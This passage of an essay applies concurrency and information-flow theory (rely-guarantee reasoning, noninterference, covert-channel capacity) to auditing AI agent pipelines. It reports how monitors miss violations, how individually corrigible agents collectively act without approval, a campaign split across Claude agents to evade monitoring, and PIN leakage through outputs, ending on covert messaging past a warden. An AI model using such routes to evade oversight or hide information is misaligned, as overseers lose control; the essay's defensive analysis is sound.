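$x$ can also end at 1 because an update is lost. A computer typically adds one to a variable in three steps: it reads the value, adds one, and writes the result back. If both parts read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and $x$ ends at 1 instead of 2. The six steps can interleave in 20 different orders, and 18 of those lose an update. The orders aren't equally likely, and the harmful ones may be rare enough for tests to miss. Each part's postcondition is that $x$ is 1, so a checker who compares the final value with either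 postcondition will accept a run that lost an update and reject one in which both updates worked.

Something similar can happen in the placebo pipeline if the extractor keeps its list of trial arms in a shared note. Suppose the note first lists azithromycin and a placebo, and the classifier reads it and records that the second arm is a placebo. The extractor then changes the second arm to "usual care", because the placebo belongs to a different trial in the same paper. The classification was right for the note the classifier read, and the final note is right for the trial, but the last component uses the old classification and answers "yes" even though this trial had no placebo.

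Around 1970, Ed Ashcroft and Zohar Manna proposed an early solution. They would turn a program with simultaneous parts into equivalent sequential programs, one for each possible order of the steps, and prove each of them correct. Two parts with $m$ and $n$ steps have $(m+n)!/(m!\,n!)$ possible orders, which is more than 150 million if each part has 15 steps.

### Checking every action against every assertion

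Susan Owicki found a way to avoid listing the orders, in her 1975 thesis and a 1976 paper with her supervisor, David Gries. The prover starts by proving each part correct as if it ran alone, writing an assertion before and after every action. An assertion is a condition that should hold at that point in the program. The prover then takes each action $T$ in one part and each assertion $A$ in another part's proof, and checks that

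$$\{A \wedge \mathrm{pre}(T)\}\; T\; \{A\},$$

where $\mathrm{pre}(T)$ is the assertion just before $T$. In other words, if $A$ is true and $T$ is about to happen, $A$ must still be true afterwards. If all these checks succeed, the proofs are interference-free, and every part's postcondition holds at the end just as if the parts had nothing in common. (Interference freedom is different from noninterference, which concerns what an observer can learn about a restricted input.)

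The separate proofs of the two increments can't be combined, because each increment falsifies the assertion $x=0$ in the other's proof. If each increment is a single indivisible action, a correct proof is possible with two extra variables. Let $a$ be 0 before the first part acts and 1 afterward, and define $b$ the same way for the second part. Each part updates its own variable in the same action as $x$. Then $x = a + b$ is true throughout, and at the end $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so $x$ is 2. The proof needs the extra variables because $x=1$ doesn't show which part has acted. Similarly, an auditor who sees only the final contents of a shared file can't tell which components have acted on it.

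The method also requires a lot of checks. With four parts that have ten actions and ten assertions each, the prover has to check each of the 40 actions against the 30 assertions in the other three parts, which makes 1,200 checks. Eight such parts require 5,600. Most of these checks are trivial, though, because an action can only interfere with an assertion in another part if it changes something shared.

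Owicki's example shows how much this helps. Two parts search an array for its first positive number, one checking the even positions and the other the odd ones. Each part records the lowest position where it has found a positive number, and it can stop early if the other has already found one at a lower position. Only one action in each part changes anything the other part reads. That action can only lower the recorded position, which can't invalidate the other part's reason for stopping, so a few lines of argument replace the whole list of checks.

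The developer checks for interference after finishing every part. If a check fails, the developer may have to redo parts that were correct on their own. The method also requires access to the assertions inside every part, and an auditor who receives only a subagent's summary has no comparable access.

### Agreeing on the interference in advance

Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) moved the agreement about interference to the start of development by adding two conditions to each part's specification. The rely condition describes the changes by other parts that the part must tolerate, and the guarantee condition limits the changes the part may make. Both relate the state before a change to the state after it. For example, the strict rely condition $x' = x$, where $x'$ is the later value, forbids other parts from changing $x$. The looser condition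 $t' \le t$ lets them lower $t$ but not raise it.

The parts can work together if every part's guarantee implies every other part's rely:

$$\mathrm{guar}_i(\sigma, \sigma') \Rightarrow \mathrm{rely}_j(\sigma, \sigma') \quad \text{for all } i \ne j,$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the states before and after. Four parts need 12 of these implications. Within each part, the developer also checks that its ten assertions survive any change the rely condition allows, and that its ten actions respect its guarantee. That comes to 92 checks instead of 1,200, and 80 of them involve only one part at a time. In the example with two increments, each part relies on $x$ staying the same while the other intends to change it, so the conflict is visible before anyone writes either part.

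Hayes and Meinicke (2026), in *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency*, illustrate the method with an ancient way of finding prime numbers. To find the primes up to 30, a program starts with the set of numbers from 2 to 30 and runs four parts at once, one each for 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each part removes the multiples of its number, except the number itself. Each part relies on the others only removing numbers, and guarantees that it removes only multiples of its own number.

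Both conditions are necessary. If another part could put 6 back, the part for 2 might finish with 6 still in the set. If parts could remove whatever they liked, they could empty the set, and every postcondition of the form "no multiples of 3 are left" would still be true. A pipeline that checks each component only against its own task can miss this second failure, because a component can complete its task and still damage something another component needed.

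In an append-only log, like the one in the DeLM system, every agent guarantees that it will only add entries, so every agent can rely on old entries staying as they are. The claim that entry 12 reports a failed test then remains true whatever the other agents do, but the claim that no entry contradicts entry 12 could become false whenever an agent adds an entry. An auditor should therefore be more suspicious of steps that depended on the log being up to date than of steps that depended on a particular entry.

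Hayes and Meinicke also prove results about when these conditions carry over from a group to its members. A group may rely on nobody outside it changing a file, but each member can't necessarily rely on the file staying the same, because other members might change it. The assumption carries over if every member also guarantees to make only changes that the rely condition allows. In a pipeline, locking a folder against outsiders doesn't protect one subagent from another on the same team.

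### Keeping memory separate

Rely and guarantee conditions are awkward when parts barely interact, as they describe the entire shared state, including everything a part leaves alone. Separation logic, which researchers developed around 2000, lets a proof mention only the memory that a program uses. Its main addition is the symbol $*$. The condition $P * R$ means that the memory splits into two pieces with nothing in common, one satisfying $P$ and the other $R$. Vafeiadis and Parkinson (2007), in *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic*, state the frame rule:

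$$\frac{\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\; C\; \{Q * R\}}$$

If program $C$ works correctly in its own piece of memory, it still works when more memory is present, and it leaves the additional memory unchanged. This holds because a triple in separation logic also requires $C$ to use only the memory that its precondition $P$ describes and any new memory it allocates. A similar rule covers two programs that run at the same time in separate pieces of memory.

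Sorting a list shows the advantage of separation logic. Quicksort divides the list into a lower and an upper part, then sorts both at once. With rely and guarantee conditions, the developer has to state that each sorting call won't touch the other's part and relies on the other call to do the same. In separation logic, the developer doesn't have to state this, because the two calls own separate memory.

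Separation logic is weaker when parts need to change the same memory. Vafeiadis and Parkinson therefore combined the two methods, using separation logic for memory that belongs to one part and rely and guarantee conditions for shared memory. Ownership can also change during a run. When a part locks a list, the list belongs to that part alone until it releases the lock, so nothing other parts do in that time can invalidate a check of the list.

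### A garbage collector that frees memory in use

Even rely and guarantee conditions have limits when parts interact closely. A garbage collector finds memory that a program no longer needs and frees it. Mordechai Ben-Ari's 1984 version does this while the program, known as the mutator, keeps running and changing the links between pieces of memory, or nodes. The collector marks the nodes in use by going through memory repeatedly, each time marking every node that a marked node links to. When a pass adds no new marks, the collector frees the unmarked nodes.

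Yatapanage (2026) explains in *The Complexity of Interference* how this could go wrong. Suppose nodes A and B are in use and marked, B links to C, and A links to nothing.

1. The collector examines A, finds no links and moves on.
2. The mutator makes A link to C.
3. The mutator deletes the link from B to C.
4. The collector examines B, which now links to nothing.

Nothing marks C, so the collector frees it even though A still links to it. Ben-Ari's algorithm prevents this by having the mutator mark C after linking A to it and before making any other change. The extra mark also makes the collector run another pass.

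An auditor could make the same mistake with a team of coding agents. If an agent moves a function from file B to file A after the auditor has read A but before the auditor opens B, the auditor will never see the function. The equivalent of Ben-Ari's solution would be for the agent to flag every function it moves.

The collector relies on the mutator to link, mark, and delete in that order. A rely condition can't express this order because it compares only the states before and after a series of changes. It has to allow the mutator to add a link before marking, since the collector may resume between those two steps. It also has to allow deletions and any sequence of allowed changes, so it ends up allowing a link followed directly by a deletion. The memory doesn't show whether this is dangerous. C might be unmarked because the mutator still has to mark it, or because the collector hasn't reached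 it.

One workaround is to add a variable that records which node the mutator has yet to mark. But then the collector's specification depends on how the mutator works internally, which rely and guarantee conditions were supposed to avoid. Another option is to state the order in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, but that requires reasoning about entire runs instead of individual changes.

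Yatapanage's alternative, "holds for all" reasoning, starts from what the collector actually needs. For every node the collector has finished with, anything it links to must have a mark, or be reachable by another route that the collector will still follow, or the number of marks must have gone up so that another pass will happen. The difficulty is that only the collector knows which nodes it has finished with. So the mutator's developer proves that the mutator's changes are safe for every possible set of finished nodes. In symbols,

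$$\forall w:\quad \mathrm{guar}_M(\sigma,\sigma') \wedge p(w,\sigma) \Rightarrow q(w,\sigma,\sigma'),$$

where $w$ is any set of nodes, $p$ is the condition that marked nodes in $w$ link only to marked nodes, and $q$ is the safety condition. The collector's developer can then substitute the collector's own private set for $w$, and neither part has to know the other's internal state.

Yatapanage hasn't finished checking the proofs by computer, which matters because several earlier proofs of this algorithm, including Ben-Ari's own, contained errors. The rule also doesn't provide $p$ and $q$, and finding them is most of the work. Yatapanage notes that rely and guarantee conditions work best for parts that run side by side and interfere only slightly, like the parallel search for primes. Pipelines whose subagents search separately and then combine their results seem to be this easier kind, but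 agents that keep revising a shared plan or codebase may be closer to the garbage collector.

### What carries over to AI components

Nobody can currently prove a Hoare triple for a large language model doing an ordinary task. The classification step in the placebo pipeline is an example, because its instruction is in English rather than exact conditions, it can give different outputs in identical runs, and it reads free text. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the first two as reasons why design by contract, in which each piece of software has explicit preconditions and postconditions, doesn't transfer directly to AI agents.

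The negative results apply to AI pipelines more readily than the positive ones. If two parts with perfect proofs can fail together because one changes something the other relied on, so can two parts that have only passed a step check. The positive results depend on premises that an AI pipeline may not meet.

The lack of an exact specification can be partly fixed. A program can check that every trial arm in a list comes with a sentence that appears word for word in the paper. Deciding whether the list is complete still takes judgement, so the proof has a gap there. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) accommodates agents' flexibility with contracts that define a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include abstaining or escalating to a person, instead of one correct output. This makes contracts much easier to write, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the procedure that decides whether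 an outcome belongs to the class.

Rely-guarantee reasoning can still work when agents sometimes fail at random. Suppose each of four agents breaks its guarantee in at most 1% of runs, as long as the others keep theirs. In any run with a broken guarantee, some agent broke its guarantee first, while its rely condition still held. So at most 4% of runs contain a broken guarantee, and the usual reasoning applies to the rest. As with the sum of undetected errors, this bound doesn't require the agents' failures to be independent. But the 1% has to hold for anything the other agents might do within their guarantees, including things that no test covered. An agent can also keep its guarantee and still get its own task wrong, so the ordinary step errors have to be added to the 4%.

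Free text is the hardest of the three. The frame rule holds only if extra memory doesn't affect a program that doesn't use it. Text in a language model's context is different because any of it can affect the model's output. In the 2023 question-decomposition experiment, wrong answers suggested by users influenced the model, although they changed none of the facts it needed. The frame rule therefore applies reasonably well to files that a component can't open, but poorly to irrelevant notes in its prompt. To use the rule in a pipeline, a developer has to keep such notes out of the context, because telling the model to ignore them doesn't give comparable assurance.

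### Contracts written for agents

Researchers nevertheless published several versions of formal contracts for agents in 2026, and these differ in what they cover. *Agent Contracts* (2026) covers an agent's inputs, outputs and skills, along with its budgets for computation and time. Budgets help control costs, but an agent can't tell from another agent's token limit which files that agent might change.

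*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) is closer to Jones's conditions. It defines contracts over the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In its example, a customer-service agent may assume that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and must guarantee that its refunds stay within the authorised limit. A program can compare a refund with a limit, so software can also monitor such a contract while the agent runs. Software can't as easily judge whether the agent understood the customer's complaint.

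Contracts often depend on each other. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent must meet its own obligations but may assume that all the others meet theirs. This apparently circular reasoning can work for rules about what must never happen, for the same reason as before. The first agent to break a rule does so while its assumptions still hold, so it has violated its own contract. The reasoning doesn't work in general for promises that something will eventually happen. If two agents each promise to publish their findings after the other has published, both can keep their promises forever without publishing anything.

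Work on combining agents' contracts is at an early stage. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses contracts that an agent satisfies with some probability, and studies the combined reliability of several such agents without assuming that they fail independently. Probabilistic contracts are older than language models, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites a 2011 theory of them in arguing for their use with agents. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes attaching a certificate to each action that lists only the resources the action reads and writes, so that something like the frame rule can combine the certificates. It also specifies rely and guarantee conditions for concurrent tool calls, but these don't yet have machine-checked proofs.

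*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) has a machine-checked result for agents with shared state, but it assumes that a lock behaves as intended. Proving that the actual lock does so remains future work. This gap is fairly modest, because it lies in ordinary software, where the theory applies directly, and other researchers have proved similar things about locks in the same programming language, Rust. However, a proof that two agents never write to a file at the same moment would not show that what they write is true.

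*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents part by part. It lists contracts for agents with unpredictable outputs as an open problem.

### Agents that would each wait for approval

Some properties fail to compose even when agents share no memory. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it and switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that a group of individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible.

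They started from an existing model of a single agent, which can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know how valuable its action would be. Its belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The person knows the true value but sometimes makes the wrong choice, more often when a parameter $\beta$ is large. Waiting is the agent's best option exactly when

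$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

So the agent defers if it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the person's judgement enough.

In the two-agent example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, and the total value is the average of the two campaigns' values, weighted in the same way. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. This gives the following expected values, with the first agent's listed first:

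| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent slightly prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48). But if both are waiting, the first agent does better by acting, because the manager might otherwise approve only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the first agent acts, the second does better by acting too. Both acting is the only stable outcome in which each agent makes a definite choice.

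This is much like a proof with a rely condition that nobody guarantees. Testing each agent alone assumes that the other is off, but nothing guarantees this. Even a guarantee that the second agent will wait wouldn't be enough here, since the first agent prefers to act when the second waits. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used a different example, in which two nations' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. That game has two stable outcomes: both sides wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each. A credible guarantee to wait would solve the problem in that game.

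Agrawal and colleagues also found a case in which corrigibility does compose. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, individually corrigible agents are corrigible as a group. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it doesn't affect the first agent's choice. But small departures from additivity can break the result. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ at 1, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5 and waits. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the agent's own contribution rises to 0.55 when the other acts, and it no longer prefers to wait.

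In general, once the other agent is acting, an agent should be judged on what its action adds. For the first advertising agent, that is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2 - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the two campaigns. This added value has an expected value of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the threshold falls to 0.16. The agent is far over the threshold, even though it passed the test when the other agent was off.

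The model is quite far from current AI systems. The agents calculate expected values exactly, know each other's beliefs, choose at the same moment and can't communicate. Communication might help them agree to wait, or might let them mislead each other. Still, the result shows that isolating agents' contexts doesn't guarantee every property, because these agents affect each other only through the consequences of their actions.

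More directly, harmless parts can combine into a harmful whole. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a cyber-espionage campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, which it then gave to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign once the group had split it up. In this case, factoring made oversight harder because the harm was apparent only from the plan that connected the subtasks.

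## Why the log of one run cannot show that components were independent

A passed step check means little if something besides the stated input influenced the output. Suppose the extractor in the placebo pipeline is allowed to see which institution a paper's authors work for, because it reads the whole paper. The classifier is not, because the developer doesn't want a famous hospital's name to affect whether a trial arm counts as a placebo. An auditor reads the log of one run and finds a correct list of arms, a sensible classification and no mention of the institution. The institution could still have affected the classification. To rule that out, the auditor would need to know what the classifier would have returned for a different institution, and the log contains no such run.

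### What noninterference requires

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard definition of this kind of independence. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To make this exact, imagine deleting everything the first group did. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands from all users, let $\mathrm{purge}_G(w)$ be the same sequence without the commands from group $G$, and let $\mathrm{see}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees afterwards. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if

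$$\mathrm{see}_u(w) = \mathrm{see}_u(\mathrm{purge}_G(w)) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

For example, suppose $G$ can create, edit and delete a certain file, which doesn't exist at the start. If these commands don't interfere with $u$, the system will always report to $u$ that the file doesn't exist, whatever $G$ has done with it.

Language models give varying outputs, so the equivalent for the placebo pipeline compares probabilities. For every paper and every pair of institutions $i$ and $j$,

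$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{paper}, i) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{paper}, j).$$

A looser policy would let the institution influence the classifier, but only through the list of arms. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) formalised policies of this type. Its main example is a device that encrypts messages before they reach a network. Information has to get from the private side to the network side, but only through the encryption unit or a bypass for the address headers. Rushby notes that what those two parts must do with the information is a separate problem. Similarly, the looser policy would not restrict how the institution affects the list, so it would permit an extractor that describes placebos more confidently when the authors are famous, which the equation above forbids.

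Rushby also presents the unwinding theorem, a way to prove noninterference one action at a time. The prover groups together all the states that look the same to a given observer. It is then enough to show that states in the same group produce the same outputs for that observer, that any action takes them to states that still look the same, and that a forbidden source's actions never change what the observer sees. These conditions must hold in every state the system could be in, including those a particular run never reached, so checking each step of one run cannot establish them. Nobody knows how to prove them for a large language model that has the restricted information in its context.

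### Properties of one run and properties of many

Many rules apply to each run separately. For example, an auditor with a complete log of a run can tell whether that run obeyed the rule "never write to the network after reading a file." *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls this kind of rule a trace property, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. If $T$ is the set of runs a system can produce and $P$ is the set of acceptable runs, the system satisfies the rule when $T \subseteq P$.

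Noninterference doesn't fit this form, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what happens in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty $H$ is a collection of acceptable sets of runs, and a system whose set of runs is $T$ satisfies it when $T \in H$. A limit on average response time over all runs is a more familiar example, since the response time of one run doesn't determine whether the system meets the limit. According to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), researchers have since developed specification languages, verification algorithms and monitors for hyperproperties, so the theory is fairly mature.

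Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where the user has an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where the same meeting is a confidential interview. The user is free in both slots in both runs, so each offer is allowed by itself. But if the reason for the meeting determined which slot the assistant offered, anyone who knew the pattern could work out the reason from the offer.

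The rule requires runs with the same permitted information to produce the same disclosure. Any single run agrees with itself, so every run is compliant on its own. A monitor that looks at one run at a time and never flags a compliant run can't flag anything, and so can't detect any violation of the rule, however intelligent it is.

Nine language models behaved as the theorem would suggest. Pandey and colleagues gave them ten versions of the scheduling case, three times each. When the models judged each action separately, eight never objected, and the ninth objected in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 1 of 30 for a harmless control. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. If the agent chooses at random, however, one such pair of runs would prove little, because the agent might have offered different slots anyway.

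The theorem does not rule out monitors that accept false alarms. A developer could block every disclosure by an agent that has read restricted information, though this would also block many harmless ones. A single log can also show an obvious breach, such as the institution's name in the classifier's prompt. The absence of the name is weaker evidence of independence, because the log may be incomplete, as it was when leftover state in a server's cache influenced agents' decisions. The institution may also have affected the wording of the list without appearing in it.

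A seemingly harmless change can also destroy noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies noninterference defined in terms of possible outputs. If a programmer removes some of the unpredictability so that the program always outputs the secret, it no longer satisfies noninterference, even though every run of the new program was possible under the old one. An auditor would therefore need to retest a pipeline after any change that made a component's choices more predictable, even if the component never did anything new.

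The example also shows a weakness in rules that consider only which outputs are possible. If the original program picks each option a third of the time, its output matches the secret in two-thirds of runs. A language model that samples its text can produce almost any output with some tiny probability, so it could satisfy such a rule while leaking a lot of information. The equation for the placebo pipeline therefore uses probabilities.

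### Confinement and the capacity of a leak

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing information to any program except its caller. He was thinking of customers who give confidential data to a service they don't fully trust. He warned that if the service leaks the data, there will generally be "no indication" that anything has gone wrong.

In the simplest leak, a service with memory can collect a customer's data and return it when the service's owner next calls, as Hook (2007) explains in *Confinement*, lecture slides on Lampson's paper. An agent whose memory persists between users can leak data the same way. Information can also leak through a covert channel, a route that wasn't designed for communication. Shmatikov's examples in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* include system load, locks and the timing of events. If two subagents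 share a rate limit, one can tell from its own delays how busy the other is.

Closing every such route is rarely practical, so it helps to bound how much a route can carry. Its capacity is the most information, on average, that one use of it can convey:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Here $X$ is the secret, $Y$ is what the observer sees, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much seeing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways a sender could choose $X$. A "yes" or "no" can carry at most one bit, and noise reduces that. Identifying one institution among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten bits, so a route with a capacity of 0.1 bits per use would need about 100 uses to identify it reliably. Probabilistic noninterference corresponds to a capacity of zero.

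### Two secure parts that leak together

Testing each component for leaks is not, in general, enough to trust the whole pipeline. McCullough (1988) studied this problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, analyses McCullough's main example, which goes roughly as follows.

A part receives confidential jobs and passes each one on when it has finished. Anyone may send it a public "cancel" command. If the part is holding a job when the command takes effect, it stays silent. Otherwise, it replies "nothing to cancel" half the time. If the part is so fast that it has always passed on its jobs before the command takes effect, it is equally likely to reply whether or not there were any jobs, so its capacity for leaking that fact is zero.

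Connect two such parts so that each passes its jobs to the other. A job that enters this loop never leaves, and one part or the other is always holding it. The public replies now have these probabilities:

| Public replies to "cancel" | No job in the loop | A job in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part replies | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first part replies | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second part replies | 25% | 25% |
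| Both parts reply | 25% | 0% |

An observer who gets two replies knows that there was no confidential job. A single reply is equally likely in both columns, so all the information comes from the top and bottom rows. McLean puts the capacity at about 0.17 bits per use, although these percentages give 0.16. Each part had a capacity of zero on its own, and nobody changed either one.

Generalised noninterference requires every possible set of confidential inputs to be compatible with every possible public behaviour. McLean proved that this property is preserved when one component feeds another and receives nothing back, but it can fail when there is feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and gave a way to connect components that preserves it with feedback.

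Other researchers strengthened the requirement on each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a property called restrictiveness, which a system has if all its parts have it, however they are connected. McLean's separability is also preserved under feedback and is simpler, but it doesn't let public events influence confidential ones at all. That would rule out a component that answers public questions using private files and keeps a private record of who asked. Requirements that work for every possible connection can be needlessly strict for a particular one, so *Applying noninterference to composition of systems* (Shi, McDermid and Moffett, 1993) uses rely and guarantee conditions to account for the actual connections.

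These theorems mostly concern which outcomes are possible, so they don't apply directly to language models. For a one-way pipeline, though, a simple argument also covers probabilities. If the distribution of the list of arms doesn't depend on the institution, and the classifier reads only the list, then the distribution of the classifier's answers doesn't depend on the institution either. The argument no longer applies if the classifier can send the extractor a question, because the question and the reply form a loop. Agents that read and write a shared log or forum have loops by default, so testing each agent separately gives much weaker evidence.

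### Changing only the institution

A paired-run test can provide evidence about independence that the log of one run cannot. Suppose a developer copies a paper that describes one trial arm vaguely and changes only the authors' institution in the copy. The developer runs the whole pipeline 100 times on each version, alternating between them so that a change to the model or server affects both equally. The classifier returns "placebo" 52 times for the original and 70 times for the copy.

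Outputs vary from run to run, so some difference would be normal even if the institution had no effect. The two sets of runs together give "placebo" 61% of the time. If that were the true rate for both institutions, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.069, and the observed gap is

$$z = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.39 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx \frac{0.18}{0.069} \approx 2.6$$

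standard deviations from zero. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 9 times in 1,000. This is fairly strong evidence that the institution influences the classifier's answer, even if all 200 logs look perfect. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 31 percentage points.

If the two institutions are equally likely, each answer leaks only about 0.025 bits about which one it was, or about one bit per 40 answers. The effect is still serious for an audit, because switching the institution changes at least 18 answers in 100 if the observed rates are right. Capacity is a good measure for someone protecting a secret, but it can make an influence on the results look negligible.

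The test doesn't show how the institution affected the answer. To find out, the developer could give the classifier the same saved list of arms in every run and leave everything else it can read as it was for each institution. If the gap remains, the institution affected the answer through something other than the list, such as a shared notes file. If the gap disappears, the effect probably came through the list, and the developer can compare the lists the extractor originally wrote for each institution. The extractor may have written "matching placebo capsule" for one and "control capsule" for the other, and both descriptions could pass a step check against the paper.

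Nor does the test identify which answers the institution changed, or show that the same thing happens with other papers.

Finding no gap would prove even less. With 100 runs per institution, a true gap of 5 points would reach the usual threshold for significance only about 11% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,500 runs per institution, and a gap of one point requires about 37,500. When outputs are random, small influences take many runs to detect because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. If a component always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair of runs with different answers would prove the influence, but pairs with the same answers still wouldn't rule it out for untested inputs.

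Testing more possible secrets requires more runs and a stricter threshold. Fifty institutions need 5,000 runs at 100 each, and they form 1,225 pairs. Even if none of the institutions had any effect, about 61 pairs would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. A simple correction that keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5% requires a $z$ of about 4.1, so the result of 2.6 would no longer be significant. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in comparing a model before and after a modification. Its method generates paired texts from the two versions in many contexts and limits the expected share of its discoveries that are false, a less strict and usually more practical standard.

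### Paired runs with language models

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested noninterference directly. They ran a security benchmark on agents twice, changing only a random seed in the Python test software. Two runs with the same seed gave identical results, but when the seeds differed, the verdict on whether the attack succeeded changed in 59 of 400 cases for Llama-3.1-8B, because the seed determined the order in which the agent saw its tools.

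Across seven agents, changing the seed changed up to 17% of an agent's verdicts but moved its overall attack success rate by at most five percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. If a famous institution made "placebo" more likely for some papers and less likely for others, a test of the placebo pipeline that pooled many papers could miss that influence for the same reason.

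Comparing runs one pair at a time can fail too. Bounite and Iklassov give the example of an attack that succeeds half the time in one condition and 60% of the time in another. A run from each condition will disagree half the time, but so will two runs from the first condition. The difference shows up only in the success rates, so the tester has to run each case many times in both conditions and compare its success rates.

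Bounite and Iklassov also tested models that decide whether to allow an agent's action, a job close to that of a step checker. When they presented the same evidence in a different order, six of seven models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of 98 proposed actions. The seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. A checker like this can pass or fail a step for reasons unrelated to the step. Part of the problem is easy to fix. When they ordered the agents' tools by a fixed key, the seed no longer changed any verdict. This is better than a passed test because the seed can no longer affect the order.

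Pandey and colleagues used paired runs to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would leak the reason for a meeting in the scheduling task. They found no leak in 80 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a significant leak, a result that was stable across random seeds. When they read the outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. The apparent leak came from a program that counted a particular word, and the agent's phrasing happened to differ. A tester should therefore decide in advance which differences matter, and still read some of the outputs.

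A sensitive enough measure may nearly always detect a difference in a model's output when the information in its prompt changes. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of a small open-weight model, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. Someone who could run the same model and calculate how likely each list was under different PINs could tell from a single list which of four PINs was present, or that there was none, 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. This works because the PIN is part of the text the model conditions on, so it slightly shifts the probability of everything the model writes. It isn't steganography, because no one designed a code.

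Finding the right PIN among all 10,000 was harder. In a preliminary test with 12 PINs, one to three lists were never enough to identify the PIN exactly. With about 20 lists each, Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered 24 of 50 new PINs, even after discarding every list that contained the PIN or a close variant. Scoring every candidate on 20 lists would have taken 200,000 model evaluations per PIN, so they used a search that scored only a few hundred candidates on all the lists. An auditor with the model's weights could use the same kind of scoring to find influences that would take far more runs to detect by counting answers.

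The experiment doesn't show that another component in a pipeline would notice or act on these shifts, and the effect may have been stronger because both the secret and the outputs were numbers. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model with restricted information in its context has a capacity of exactly zero. Instructions helped only partly. A warning that someone would audit the outputs for leaks reduced accuracy from 79.2% to 44.0%, still more than twice the rate for guessing. Leaving the model less choice worked better. When asked to list whole numbers from 1 to 10, it produced nearly identical lists whatever the PIN, and accuracy fell to 20%.

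## Hidden information in permitted messages

In the placebo pipeline, a correct list of trial arms can pass its step check and still carry information to the classifier that the auditor doesn't notice. A developer can sometimes close a covert channel like a shared rate limit, but can't remove the list, because the classifier needs it.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of this situation dates from 1983. In it, two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden's staff carry their messages. The warden allows this only because the staff can read every message, and will stop it if any message looks like a code. The warden might forge messages, so the prisoners insist on a way to verify who wrote each one.

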